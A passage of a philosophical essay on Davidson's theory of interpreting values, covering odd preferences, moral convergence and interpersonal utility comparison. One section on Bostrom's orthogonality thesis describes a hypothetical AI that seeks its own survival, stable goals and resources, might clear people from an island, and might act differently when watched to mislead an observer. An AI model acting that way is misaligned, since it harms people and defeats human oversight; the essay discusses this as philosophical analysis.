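If the agent has no such reason, Anscombe's limit is the weakest. She asks what appeals to someone about the thing they want. In December the agent can answer that green is cheerful, and in January that blue is. Each answer is good by itself, and her question doesn't address the switch between them. Williams can object to the switch. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would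 choose agony on Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. His preferences are consistent, but most people find them irrational because the day of the week makes no difference to how bad the agony will be. The date seems equally irrelevant to the merits of green glass.

Lewis's limit of 1983 is the clearest guide for the interpreter. In November, she should presume that the agent wants green things. But if it stores blue glass all through December and starts filling its jar with it on 1 January, she should accept that all along it wanted green things before the new year and blue things afterwards. An interpreter who refused to consider such a strange want would have to call the stockpile a mistake, and would keep expecting the agent to return to green.

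The interpreter might also be wrong about which want is the strange one. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise, and "bleen" for the reverse. People who grew up with these words would say that an agent who collected green glass both before and after that date had switched from grue things to bleen ones. Lewis would answer that green things resemble each other whatever words people use, and this is surely right about green and grue. The interpreter's own sense of resemblance is less reliable. Suppose an agent collects green glass until 1 January and blue glass afterwards, and that new lamps installed in its workshop that day make blue glass look to it exactly as green glass looked before. The agent has wanted things with the same look throughout, but the interpreter, who sees the colours differently, thinks that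 its wants depend on the date. She could correct this mistake by finding out how the glass looks to the agent, and she wouldn't need to care for that look herself.

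## How far an agent's values can differ from the interpreter's

An interpreter might share a framework with a stranger and still disagree with them about many things. In "The Objectivity of Values" (1995), Davidson argues that such disagreements have right answers, because judgements of value are true or false in much the same way as factual judgements. He also expects people to agree on basic values if they fully understand one another and are "enlightened", meaning correct about all the non-evaluative facts (p. 49). If he is right, any remaining disagreement about basic values between the interpreter and the stranger comes from ignorance, confusion or a poor translation.

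### Whether values can be true

Davidson calls a judgement objective if its truth value doesn't depend on who makes it, or on the society or period they live in (p. 42). This is compatible with a good deal of relativism. In an example he takes from Plato, it may be right to give a weapon to a man beset by thieves, but wrong to give it to a deranged man who wants to kill himself. There is an answer in each case, though it depends on the circumstances. Similarly, "It's raining" can be true in Bergen and false in Cairo without being a matter of opinion.

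One of Davidson's arguments is about the word "and". Someone may say "I ought to visit my sick friend and I will" (p. 48). The second half is plainly true or false. Davidson thinks the only good account of "and" is that it makes a true sentence out of two true ones, so the first half must also be capable of being true. This seems right, but it establishes little, because a more thoroughgoing relativist could agree that the sentence is true and add that the speaker's own standards make it true.

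J. L. Mackie, the best-known recent opponent of objective values, doubted that values were part of the fabric of the world. Davidson thinks it is a mistake to ask where values are, because properties such as the redness of a postbox don't have locations, even though the postbox does. He says on page 47 that objectivity depends on whether the same features of things regularly cause the same attitudes in different observers, with some explanation when they don't. For example, if two people see a man yank a child by the arm and only one is indignant, the explanation may be that the other noticed he was pulling the child out of the way of a car.

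Davidson also accepts that correct principles can conflict (pp. 41–42). Someone who must choose between staying with an ailing mother and joining the resistance will neglect a real obligation either way. Some philosophers infer that neither obligation is objectively valid. Davidson replies that a correct principle can apply to a case and still give way to a more pressing one. This is a good answer, but it doesn't explain why two people in the same position should make the same choice.

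### What it takes to disagree

Davidson bases his case for agreement on what disagreement requires. A dispute needs a proposition that one side affirms and the other denies, and two crowds throwing rocks at each other may have no such proposition, though they are in conflict (p. 42). Suppose the interpreter calls a gift generous and the stranger says it wasn't. If the stranger's word applies to any large gift, whatever the motive, the interpreter has mistranslated it and they are not contradicting each other. To disagree genuinely, they must have the same gift in mind and share criteria for generosity. Davidson concludes that the shared criteria supply an answer to the question of who is right (p. 50).

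Davidson adds that a difference we can't put down to ignorance or confusion isn't genuine, and that finding one is "a sign of bad interpretation" (p. 51). His example is from Patagonia, where Darwin thought the people were brutes who spoke in grunts. Thomas Bridges, a missionary in the 1880s, learned their language and found it had a complex structure and a large vocabulary. Fergestad (2026), in *Triangulation and Ethics*, reads Davidson as allowing that we may fail to understand people whose way of life is too different from ours. This reading fits the example, since Darwin did fail, and it fits Davidson's strongest conclusion, which concerns only creatures that nobody could understand even in principle.

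Davidson's principle about basic norms describes a scale. The more an interpreter relies on a norm to understand someone, "the less content we can give to the idea that we disagree" about it (p. 50). At one end are the rule for "and" and Davidson's principle of continence, the requirement to do what you judge best in light of all your reasons. An interpreter could hardly discover that the stranger rejects continence altogether, because she relied on what the stranger did to work out what they judged best. At the other end might be the view that the eldest child should inherit the house. She can attribute that view or its opposite to the stranger without changing anything else in her interpretation. How much agreement we should expect about kindness or fairness depends on where they belong on the scale, which we can't work out from the principle.

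### Communists, libertarians and the Taliban

Lillehammer accepts Davidson's theory of interpretation for the sake of argument and asks how much agreement would follow from it. To answer this, he first has to decide what three of Davidson's words mean.

A "basic" value could be one that other values derive from, or one that is general rather than particular. Agreement on basic values could also just mean agreement on a large proportion of values. Lillehammer thinks Davidson most plausibly means values that are central to making sense of someone. "Enlightened" is also hard to interpret, because Davidson thinks all mental concepts are partly normative, which could mean that facts about people's beliefs and desires aren't non-evaluative. In that case we couldn't ask what enlightened people would want, so Lillehammer counts these facts as non-evaluative. Values that "converge" could agree in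 either of the ways that Harry's and Andy's wants for eels could, and Lillehammer counts both as convergence.

On these readings, the convergence claim might only repeat that people who understand each other share some central values. That would leave most disputes where they were. As Lillehammer points out, communists, socialists, liberals, libertarians and the Taliban can all be said to believe in justice. Davidson seems to want more, and Lillehammer reconstructs an argument for it from the remarks about shared criteria. Applied to a dispute about whether a tax is just, it goes like this:

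1. The two sides disagree only if both are using the same concept of justice.
2. Anyone who has that concept accepts the criteria for applying it.
3. So one side must be wrong about whether the tax meets the criteria.
4. To be wrong about this is to be ignorant of some non-evaluative fact.
5. So people who knew all the non-evaluative facts would agree.

Premise 4 is doubtful because criteria can themselves be evaluative. In Lillehammer's example, whether it is right to pay someone a compliment may depend on whether it will do him good. Two friends could agree that the compliment would make him work harder and also make him rather vain, but disagree about whether that was good for him. Criteria may also conflict, and there can be more than one reasonable way to weigh them against each other.

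Existing criteria may not settle new cases either. Davidson accepts this for "very difficult or unusual moral problems", which he thinks may have no clear answer (p. 51). Lillehammer replies that many difficult problems are not unusual. People argue constantly about abortion and income tax, and they have proposed many criteria without reaching agreement.

Premise 2 is also open to question, because people can dispute the criteria themselves. One person may think that a just wage reflects effort, and another that it reflects need. An employer with a fixed sum to divide would have to choose between these views, and it wouldn't help to be told that the two people have different concepts and so aren't really disagreeing about justice.

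Lillehammer concludes that convergence follows only for comparatively basic values. The clearest cases are formal ones, such as consistency. Davidson himself says that conceptions of fairness, justice and social welfare have no favoured role when we attribute attitudes to people (p. 74). This leaves a large difference between values and ordinary facts. Two people can understand each other without agreeing on how many moons Jupiter has, and nobody thinks this makes the number of moons less objective.

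The objection seems right about what Davidson has shown, but it doesn't establish that questions about taxes or wages have no correct answers. There may be correct answers that people can miss even when they know all the non-evaluative facts. We would need another argument for them, though, since understanding each other wouldn't be enough to lead people to them.

Lillehammer quotes a 1989 paper in which David Lewis called a view like Davidson's "intelligible and interesting, but too good to be true". Lewis's own account of interpretation required charity about values, so he wasn't rejecting charity itself. In the same paper he proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it once we had imagined it as fully as possible, and he left open whether everyone would have the same dispositions. His remark is not an argument, but it is reasonable to want strong evidence before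 accepting that people who disagree with us about basic values must have misunderstood something.

### Reasons for playing chess

Pascal Engel questions more generally whether desires are enough like beliefs for Davidson to treat them in parallel. In Argumenta's *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (2017), he points out that if someone believes a cloud is passing over the sun, we can also credit them with the belief that opaque things block light, but if someone wants an ice cream, we can't conclude that they want a strawberry one. Engel thinks only desires that involve a belief in the value of their object could support Davidson's argument. Even then, he sees no guarantee that people will share criteria for settling disputes. Defining the right criteria as the ones enlightened people would agree on would assume the agreement Davidson is trying to establish.

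Ludwig argues that an interpreter identifies beliefs and desires differently because they have different functions. Beliefs are supposed to match the world, so she can look for what regularly causes them. Desires are supposed to get the world to match them, so she has to identify them indirectly, by finding which ones would make sense of the person's actions. Ludwig concludes that she may need to agree with someone about the facts to work out what they want, but she doesn't need to share their values.

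Robert Myers, in his book with Claudine Verheggen, defends Davidson by starting from beliefs about what people have reason to do. According to Myers, these normative beliefs get their content the same way beliefs about rain do, through people responding together to things around them. If so, the usual argument that an interpreter must find a stranger's beliefs largely true also applies to normative beliefs. Myers then extends the argument to desires, because he thinks a person's desires, taken as a whole, are sensitive to their normative beliefs.

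Much of the argument between Myers and Ludwig is about an example involving a chess player. In *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Paul Hurley*, Myers (2020) discusses a player who wants to win but isn't tempted to pick weak opponents, because she values winning for the skill it takes. He thinks this shows that her desire depends on a belief about reasons. Ludwig can explain why she isn't tempted with decision theory alone. Suppose she gives developing her skill a weight of 10 and winning a weight of 2, and compares two kinds of opponent.

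| Opponent | Chance of developing her skill | Chance of winning | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 9 |
| Weak | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 |

She chooses the strong opponent, and the calculation doesn't refer to reasons. Myers would object that it still gives some weight to the better chance of winning, although she may see nothing in favour of beating a beginner. Ludwig can allow for this by giving winning a weight of zero and treating it only as a means to developing her skill. Myers then asks whether she would see something in favour of every possible way of getting better at chess. He thinks she might not, and that the Humean will face the same question about each further desire.

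This isn't clearly a problem for the Humean. Explanations of what someone wants have to stop somewhere, and a person may find some things attractive however those things come about. Myers admits that neither side can settle the matter by appealing to its preferred conclusion, and he recommends his account as part of a larger view that also makes sense of objective reasons. Paul Hurley (2020), in *Davidson's Debt to Anscombe*, agrees with Myers that Davidson gave up the Humean view of desire, but thinks Davidson replaced it with the view that desires consist partly of evaluative judgements.

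The review of *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that Myers thinks Davidson should have arrived at T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. The review also repeats the worry that much about values may remain indeterminate.

### The missionary's dictionary

Even if Myers is right about desire, he needs shared causes to determine what normative beliefs are about. He accepts that shared causes can do this only if some properties are both normative and causal. The cruelty of an act, for instance, would have to cause people to believe there is reason to stop the act.

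Fergestad describes how a child might come to respond in this way. Adults praise the child for condemning a father who beats his children, and correct the child for saying that the victim deserved it. Eventually the child sees the beating as wrong without first noticing a neutral event and then judging it. This account of moral education is plausible, but another community could just as easily praise a child for saying that the beating was deserved. Children in both communities would learn to respond as their elders did, and an interpreter would still have to decide whether the two communities' words of condemnation meant the same thing.

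R. M. Hare described a similar problem in *The Language of Morals* (1952), where a missionary visits an island of cannibals who praise people for being bold and collecting more scalps than average. The missionary translates their word of praise as "good" because they use it to commend people, although he would never apply it to the same people himself. If he went by what regularly prompts the word, as an interpreter does with "rain", he would translate it as something closer to "bold and bloodthirsty".

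This is a problem for Myers, because it suggests that an evaluative word gets much of its meaning from what people do with it. The cannibals could then be wrong about much of what is good and still be talking about goodness. Davidson says that if speakers deviate wildly from our usage, we can always decide that they don't mean what we do (p. 48). That seems a poor decision here, since the missionary could then not say that he and the cannibals disagree. Myers could reply that they must agree about many other good things, such as food, shelter and friends. They probably do, but this could be because they have similar human needs, and it doesn't show that the missionary had to find agreement to translate the word.

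### A people who prize suffering

If travellers report that a certain people consider suffering good in itself, the interpreter should first suspect that the travellers have misunderstood. These people may believe that hardship makes the young strong or atones for wrongdoing. If so, she would share their ends and would only have to decide whether suffering achieves them.

If the travellers insist on "in itself", how these people behave matters. In one version of the story, they look for opportunities to suffer, relax when it starts, and are sorry when it stops. The interpreter would then have good reason to doubt the translation, as with the sentence that seemed to mean "I am in agony". Davidson's principle works well here, because aversion is so basic to our understanding of suffering that we can hardly make sense of the idea of people who have no aversion to it.

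In another version, they scream and pull away from a hot stove like anyone else, but when they are calm, they say that more suffering makes a life better. They give no further reason, and they turn down painkillers. Nobody could doubt that they mean suffering, and we can say exactly how they disagree with us about its value.

Davidson has to put this down to ignorance or confusion, or else say that it isn't genuine. These people may well be confused, as they may never have asked themselves why they turn down painkillers but not food. The interpreter should ask them to explain. Fergestad stresses that when two observers discuss another person's action, they can't ignore what that person says about it, because it may change their understanding of what the action was. But if the interpreter has asked and found no confusion, and every other translation makes these people harder to understand,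 then her interpretation is the best there is, and it includes a value she can't explain. An inexplicable difference is a good reason to look for a better interpretation, but there may not be one.

A milder form of the view is quite common. Some retributivists think it good in itself that people who have done terrible things should suffer for them, even if this deters nobody. Their opponents think such suffering is at best a necessary evil. Each side understands the other well, and both include informed people. So an interpreter is unlikely to find people with no aversion to suffering, but she may easily meet some who think some suffering is good.

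### Two villages and a thief

The next case involves much smaller differences. Two villages both value their children's safety, hospitality, honesty, loyalty to relatives, and hard work. In each village, a man steals money and hides at his cousin's house, and a magistrate comes to the door. The cousin in the hill village tells the truth, the cousin in the river village lies, and the neighbours approve in both cases. Everyone in both villages thinks that honesty and loyalty to relatives both matter.

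Five values form ten pairs. If the villages rank them the same way, except that honesty comes just above loyalty in the hills and just below it by the river, they agree on nine pairs out of ten. An interpreter from the hills would have all the common ground that Davidson would require, which would help her find the one difference. But it wouldn't remove that difference, which would come up whenever someone had to choose between being loyal to a relative and telling the truth.

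How much the two villages' values overlap also depends on whether we compare what they value or how they rank it. If the river village ranked the whole list in reverse order, both villages would still value the same five things, but they would disagree about which matters more in all ten pairs.

A relativist would say that the lie is right by the river and wrong in the hills. Davidson could accept this if the circumstances differed in a relevant way. Perhaps people by the river confide in their relatives on the understanding that the relatives will never repeat what they hear. The cousin there would betray a confidence by telling the truth, while the cousin in the hills would not. Both villages could then be right without disagreeing.

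But the villagers may be judging the same lie, with the same understanding of what the cousin had promised. Davidson would then have to find ignorance or confusion on one side, and there may be none. He could say that the ranking of honesty and loyalty isn't a basic value. That would preserve his claim about convergence but make it irrelevant to a kind of dispute that people care about a great deal. Or he could say that the question has no answer, like some of the moral problems he mentions on page 51. His definition allows this, since an objective judgement can be "possibly neither" true nor false (p. 42). But as Lillehammer observes, that definition would make all value judgements objective even if none of them were true, which can't be what Davidson had in mind.

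### Counting grains of sand

The villagers have similar ends, but some possible agents might share none of ours. In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defends his orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve things. One of his examples is an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

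Bostrom also argues that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same means. An agent can achieve most goals more easily if it stays in existence, keeps the same goals, thinks more clearly, and has better technology and more resources. An agent whose final goal is to count grains of sand will therefore want electricity, spare parts and protection from storms.

These shared means would help an interpreter who had never heard of the agent's goal. If she saw the agent buy solar panels and then move them out of the shade, she could easily work out that it wanted power and knew that panels need light, because she wants power herself. But nearly every goal gives an agent a reason to get power, so she would learn almost nothing about which goal it has. Suppose she thinks the agent is equally likely to have the goal of counting sand or making paperclips, and that either kind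 of agent would buy solar panels 95 per cent of the time. After seeing it buy them, she should still think the two goals equally likely.

The agent's less familiar behaviour would be much more informative. It sieves the beach and marks each grain. It won't sell sand at any price, but will happily give away the gravel underneath. When the count is interrupted, it starts again from the last marked grain. She could infer from this that it wanted to count the sand, without having the slightest wish to count any herself. (An agent that knew she was watching might behave differently to mislead her, but people can do that too.)

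Whether Davidson must deny that this agent has values depends on what "basic" means. If basic values are the ones that others derive from, the sand counter shares none of ours, and Davidson would have to say that it has no values even though the interpreter has just worked out what they are. Lillehammer instead takes basic values to be the ones most central to making sense of an agent. This reading is better, and on it the sand counter shares many of our basic values. It is consistent, acts on its best judgement, and wants power and safety. Wanting power is a value in Davidson's broad sense, even if the agent doesn't want it for its own sake. Davidson can therefore accept that the sand counter has values and shares a common framework with us. The sand counter could share that framework and still clear the island of people who kept treading on the beach.

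Davidson's claim about convergence is harder to maintain. Suppose the agent knows all the non-evaluative facts and understands us perfectly, but still wants to count sand, and we still think this is a waste of the island. Davidson could compare us to the crowds throwing rocks, who are in conflict without disagreeing about any proposition. But he also says that creatures capable of thought and action have evaluative concepts and use them in making judgements (p. 54). The sand counter would presumably judge that it is good to count sand. We would then disagree with it, though neither side is ignorant or obviously confused. Davidson would have to either give up convergence for cases like this or say that the interpreter had misunderstood an agent whose behaviour she could explain and predict very well.

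Myers has a similar choice between two explanations of the sand counter. If desires as a whole aim to get right what there is reason to do, the sand counter may believe that it has most reason to count sand, and be badly wrong. Alternatively, its desires may not respond to its beliefs about reasons. Myers could accept this, because he says only that people's desires are typically sensitive to such beliefs. Ludwig's Humean has no difficulty with the sand counter, since it gives all the weight to one thing.

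Bostrom considers how we could predict the behaviour of an agent whose values differ greatly from ours. He suggests that we might do so from what its designers intended, from the human mind it was copied from (if it was), or from the means that almost any goal requires. He doesn't ask what would justify an observer in saying that it has one goal and not another. He also mentions that a highly capable system could be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to our beliefs and desires. Davidson would say that such a system had no values. Bostrom could agree, because the orthogonality thesis is meant to help us predict what a system will do, and the system would behave the same way whatever we called its internal states.

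Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that Bostrom's thesis is plausible only for intelligence in the narrow sense of skill at achieving given goals. An agent with more general intelligence, they say, could also reflect on whether its goals were worth pursuing. Like Bostrom, they are concerned with what an agent would do, not with how anyone would interpret it. If the sand counter did reflect, it would need some standard to judge that its goal wasn't worth pursuing. The norms that Davidson can show it shares with us are mainly norms of consistency, which an agent can satisfy while counting sand for ever.

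## Comparing how strongly two agents value something

An interpreter may know that two people want different things and still need to find out whose preference is stronger. Richard Jeffrey described a brother and sister, Adam and Eve, choosing soup for lunch. Adam loves clam chowder and finds tomatoes repulsive, while Eve moderately likes tomato soup and is indifferent to the chowder. They agree on the chowder because both can see that Adam's preference is stronger.

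People judge every day that one person wants something more than another does, but it is hard to say what makes such a judgement correct. In "The Interpersonal Comparison of Values" (1986), Davidson argues that anyone who can attribute preferences to other people already has a basis for comparing them. If he is right, the common framework we use to find out what people want also lets us compare how strongly they want it.

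### Two buyers and one house

On page 61, Davidson imagines that B and C both want to buy A's house, and A would like to know which of them wants it more. Davidson gives no figures, but suppose that for each buyer, staying put is worth 0 and the best home they can imagine is worth 1. B thinks the house is exactly as good as a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of that best home and a 40 per cent chance of staying put, so it is worth 0.6 to B. C thinks it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of each, so it is worth 0.5 to C.

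We chose to run C's scale from 0 to 1 and could equally well double it. So although B seems to want the house more, we can't conclude that from these numbers.

| | Staying put | The house | The best home | Chance of the best home that is as good as the house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 60% |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| C, with the scale doubled | 0 | 1.0 | 2 | 50% |

On the doubled scale, C's gamble is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.0, still the same as the house, so C makes the same choices as before. Amin and Singh's agents also behaved the same after their rewards were shifted and rescaled. But the comparison between the buyers changes. B would gain 1.2 times as much from the house as C on C's original scale, and only 0.6 times as much on the doubled one.

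The bids don't show whether B or C values the house more. What someone bids depends on how much they value the house relative to whatever else they could do with the money. Doubling C's scale would double the value of both, so C's bid would stay the same. Davidson adds that if A treats B's higher bid as a reason to sell to B, she is already making a value judgement (p. 62).

List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, quotes the nineteenth-century economist Stanley Jevons, who thought that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, and that nobody would ever find out if the difference were the same in every respect. Many economists have concluded that comparisons between people have no empirical meaning.

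### Giving everyone the same top and bottom

The philosopher Frederic Schick proposed in 1971 that we assign one value to everyone's best outcome and another to everyone's worst, much as we could set thermometers to agree at the freezing and boiling points of water. B would then get the house, because its value would be 0.6 for B and 0.5 for the other agent.

Schick defended this as a just way of treating people alike, so Davidson counts it as a moral decision (p. 63). A basis for comparison, in Davidson's sense, can't be something that one society is free to adopt and another to reject. Davidson thought Jeffrey's more flexible proposal was basically right, but complained that Jeffrey gave no reason for thinking so.

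Schick's rule can also give odd results. Suppose C dreads having to move in with an estranged brother, and C's choices between gambles show that this would be as far below staying put as the best home is above it. If we give moving in with the brother a value of 0 and the best home a value of 1, staying put is worth 0.5 and the house 0.75. C's gain from the house has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25 only because we included a worse possible outcome.

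The rule has a non-moral defence. According to List, the philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks it is warranted if we are comparing how fully people's preferences are satisfied, since nobody can do better than get their first choice. But Hausman denies that utilitarians need this kind of comparison, and A can't learn from it how much either buyer cares.

### Similar behaviour and similar feelings

The economist John Harsanyi thought that comparisons of how strongly people feel were factual. In 1955 he argued that if two people behave alike in every way we can observe, it is unscientific to suppose that one feels more than the other. He thought we could also compare people who are different, once we knew how feelings depend on things like physique and upbringing.

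In one of Harsanyi's examples, two workers have the same economic needs, but one will do the same job for lower wages. That worker has a more robust physique, so we might say that he or she minds the labour less. Davidson accepts this explanation but denies that it needs a common scale (pp. 65–66). Suppose that an hour's work has a value of −12 for the robust worker and each pound of wages has a value of 1, so this worker will accept anything over £12 an hour. If we multiply both values by ten, the worker will still accept anything over £12. Physique explains the difference in wages equally well on either scale.

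Davidson agrees with Harsanyi that we shouldn't attribute different mental states to people when all the evidence for those states is the same. The principle applies to beliefs, because someone with different beliefs would choose differently. But a different unit of value wouldn't change anyone's choices, so Davidson sees no evidence for or against a common unit, and he says of the two workers' scales that "there is no motive for making any choice at all."

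Harsanyi could reply that assuming people who behave alike also feel alike is simpler. Rossi (2006), in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, answers that we can suppose the strengths of their preferences are the same, suppose they are different, or suppose nothing about how they compare. The first is simpler than the second, but the third assumes even less and explains their behaviour just as well. Rossi admits that people may have conflicting intuitions about this.

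List is more sympathetic to Harsanyi. When another English speaker says "rabbit", we assume they mean what we do, even if Quine is right that other translations fit the evidence. List thinks we can adopt a similar convention about feelings, which would let us compare them even if the evidence doesn't settle the comparison. This is a plausible account of how we treat people who are much like us, but a convention isn't the kind of basis Davidson is looking for.

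### Counting the smallest noticeable differences

Ilmar Waldner suggested in 1972 using the smallest difference in value a person can notice as a common unit. The idea goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham. If B noticed 30 steps of improvement between staying put and the house, and C noticed 40, C would want the house more.

In 1959 Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak reported an experiment on a closely related hypothesis. Davidson is willing to suppose that, for each person, the steps would match the scale we get from gambles (pp. 66–67). This would show that B's steps are all the same size, but not that they are the same size as C's. If a fussy diner notices twenty steps between a canteen lunch and a banquet, and an easygoing friend notices five, it doesn't follow that the banquet matters four times as much to the fussy diner.

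List shows more generally what such methods have to assume. Let *g* be some observable sign of how much person *i* prefers *x* to *y*, such as how readily they choose it. If *u* stands for the value that person *i* places on each option, we can write:

*g*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) = ψ(*u*ᵢ(*x*) − *u*ᵢ(*y*))

Here ψ is the rule that turns a difference in value into the sign. If ψ is the same for everyone, people who show the same sign have the same difference in value. But if we multiplied one person's values by ten and supposed that this person shows a tenth as much for any given difference, the signs would be exactly the same. So however many signs we measure, we can't determine from them whether to assume that ψ is the same for everyone. Comparing people with the softmax rule requires a similar assumption, that everyone has the same sensitivity.

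Methods of this kind still have supporters. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends comparisons of utility between people using the economist Francis Edgeworth's similar idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness.

### Comparing through the interpreter

Davidson rejects moral rules as a basis for the comparison because they are chosen, and factual theories because a common scale adds nothing to what they explain. He thinks we already make the comparison when we work out what someone wants (p. 67). In his view, finding out what B and C prefer and comparing their preferences depend on each other, although we tend to think A does one and then the other before deciding what to do. To find out what B wants, A has to describe B's wants in her own sentences and fit them as well as she can to her own values. She does the same with C, so she has already related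 both buyers' values to hers.

An interpreter doesn't choose this basis, because she can't choose to do without her own central values. Davidson concludes that having it as a basis involves no moral judgement (p. 73). He doesn't claim to offer a method for difficult cases (p. 59), and he admits that we could explain someone's behaviour equally well after changing the scale of their values (p. 73). In his view, we relate other people's preferences to our own because we need to identify those preferences, not because we need to explain behaviour.

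This admission is a problem for him if A can also identify preferences equally well on any scale, and it seems that she can. The choice of unit made no difference to the procedure in "Expressing Evaluations", so A would translate all of B's sentences the same way whichever unit she used, and could finish interpreting B without settling on one.

Davidson might answer that charity requires her to match B's and C's values to hers in strength as well as content. She could look for a scale on which ordinary things matter to them about as much as they do to her. Suppose she tries this for three things, measuring each by how much better it is to have it than to go without.

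| | A good meal | A warm bed | A holiday | The house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's own values | 1 | 2 | 4 | |
| B, matched to A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| C, matched on meals and beds | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| C, matched on holidays | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

A can easily match B. C cares less about holidays, relative to the other two things, than A does. If A matches C on meals and beds, B wants the house more, by 6 to 5. If she matches C on holidays, C wants it more, by 10 to 6. Davidson says that the match should be as close as possible, but doesn't say which things should count most. A could reasonably prefer to match on meals and beds, because there are two of them or because people need them more. But both rows for C represent the same preferences, and A must already know those preferences to fill in either row.

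Even B's perfect match depends on assuming that a warm bed matters as much to B as to A. If B cared ten times as much about everything, A would have the same evidence. Matching in this way resembles Schick's rule, with meals and beds in place of the best and worst outcomes. Davidson needs to show that interpretation requires this kind of matching, and his account doesn't seem to show that.

Rossi reaches a similar conclusion. On his reading, interpretation makes other people's attitudes comparable to ours in their role, content and structure. Each person's preferences must have some strength relative to each other, since this affects what the person does, but we can interpret people without knowing how those strengths compare with ours. Even if everyone had to believe that the strengths were comparable, this would not help Davidson. Charity implies that most shared beliefs are true, but this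 one could be an exception.

Ruth Weintraub raised a related objection in 1998. As Gandjour (2024) reports in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, she thought Davidson's argument would at most force us to place everyone's values within the same interval, which doesn't show how intense anyone's preferences are.

### A more modest argument

Davidson's argument is transcendental, meaning it starts from something we evidently do, such as interpreting each other, and infers what must be true for that to be possible. Barry Stroud objected in 1968 that ambitious arguments of this kind may show only that we must believe something, not that it is true. Rossi (2011), in *Transcendental Arguments and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, agrees that Davidson's original argument fails, partly for this reason. He replaces it with a modest version, which aims to show that our beliefs about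 how people's preferences compare can be justified, without proving them true.

Gandjour explains that this version relies on what Rossi calls the principle of similarity. When we interpret other people, we believe they would form the same preferences we would in the same circumstances. Suppose B has three children in a two-room flat, and C would merely like a larger garden. A may think she would want the house much more in B's circumstances than in C's. If she is justified in thinking that B and C would respond as she would, she is also justified in thinking that B wants it more than C does.

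The modest argument can show that A's belief is justified only on an "internal" account of justification, on which a belief can be justified by how things stand from the believer's own point of view. Rossi (2009) says in his thesis, *Interpersonal comparisons of utility*, that the argument works only for those who accept coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. On such a view, A's belief could be justified even if C felt everything much more intensely than A would.

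Gandjour doubts that the principle can provide a common unit, because it is about people in the same circumstances, and B and C are in different ones. He thinks it allows us to compare only ratios. We might learn that B wants the house three times as much as a new car, and C only twice as much. But doubling every value on C's scale would leave C's ratio at two, so we can't tell from the ratios whether B's gain would outweigh C's loss.

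Rossi could answer that A can imagine herself in both sets of circumstances and compare the two on her own scale. This would give her a common unit, but only if the principle covers how strongly people want things as well as what they want. Gandjour thinks Rossi means that it does, and notes that the principle closely resembles Harsanyi's. Interpreting someone probably doesn't commit us to this stronger principle, since A could work out all of B's preferences without it.

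Rossi (2014), in *Simulation theory and interpersonal utility comparisons reconsidered*, instead draws on Alvin Goldman's theory that we understand other people by simulating their states of mind. He argues that we might be able to compare people's utilities in a way that meets scientific standards, provided that certain conditions hold. The case for such comparisons would then rest on how reliable simulation is rather than on what interpretation requires.

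### Shared content without shared units

If Davidson's answer fails, A can still know that both buyers want the house, why they want it, and what each would give up for it, but she can't tell from this which of them wants it more.

List distinguishes comparisons that the evidence leaves open from comparisons that have no correct answer. Someone who thinks that feelings have a definite strength, perhaps fixed by the state of the brain, can say that A just doesn't know the answer. Davidson can't easily say this, because he ties what desires are to what interpretation can find (pp. 69–70). If interpretation doesn't fix a common unit, his view suggests that there is no fact about who wants the house more. His comparison with Celsius and Fahrenheit doesn't help, because we know how to convert between those scales, but nobody has given A a way to convert B's scale into C's.

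People may still be able to settle their disputes. Rossi suggests that when they seem to be comparing strengths, they may be comparing how good each person's reasons are, or following a rule that requires no common unit. One such rule, minimax relative concession, is to choose the option that makes the largest concession as small as possible, with each person's concession measured as a share of the most they could have gained.

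This rule can explain the choice of soup. Suppose both children value having no lunch at 0. Adam values the chowder at 10 and the tomato soup at 0, and Eve values the chowder at 2 and the tomato soup at 4.

| Lunch | What Adam gives up | What Eve gives up | Larger share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chowder | 0 | (4 − 2) / 4 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tomato soup | (10 − 0) / 10 = 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rule picks the chowder, as the children did. It would do so even if we multiplied all of Eve's values by a hundred, because her share would still be 0.5. But dividing by the most each child could gain has the same effect as giving each child's favourite soup a value of 1. Davidson would therefore complain that this rule, like Schick's, expresses a decision about what is fair.

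## Reading the values of AI systems

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that learns to predict how a text will continue. Developers usually train it further to give answers that people rate highly. If someone asks a model what it values, it replies in fluent English, whereas an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language has to do a great deal of work before she can understand a word. But we can only learn a model's values from its replies if it has values, and philosophers disagree about whether it does.

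### Whether there is anything to read

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. In the simpler version in Davidson's "Turing's Test" (1990), the interrogator faces a single object and has to decide whether it thinks. If it answers in good English and seems to know a lot about the world, Davidson accepts that somebody's thought must lie behind the answers, but it could be the programmer's (p. 82). The programmer may have understood English and set up connections between words, which the machine follows without meaning anything by the words.

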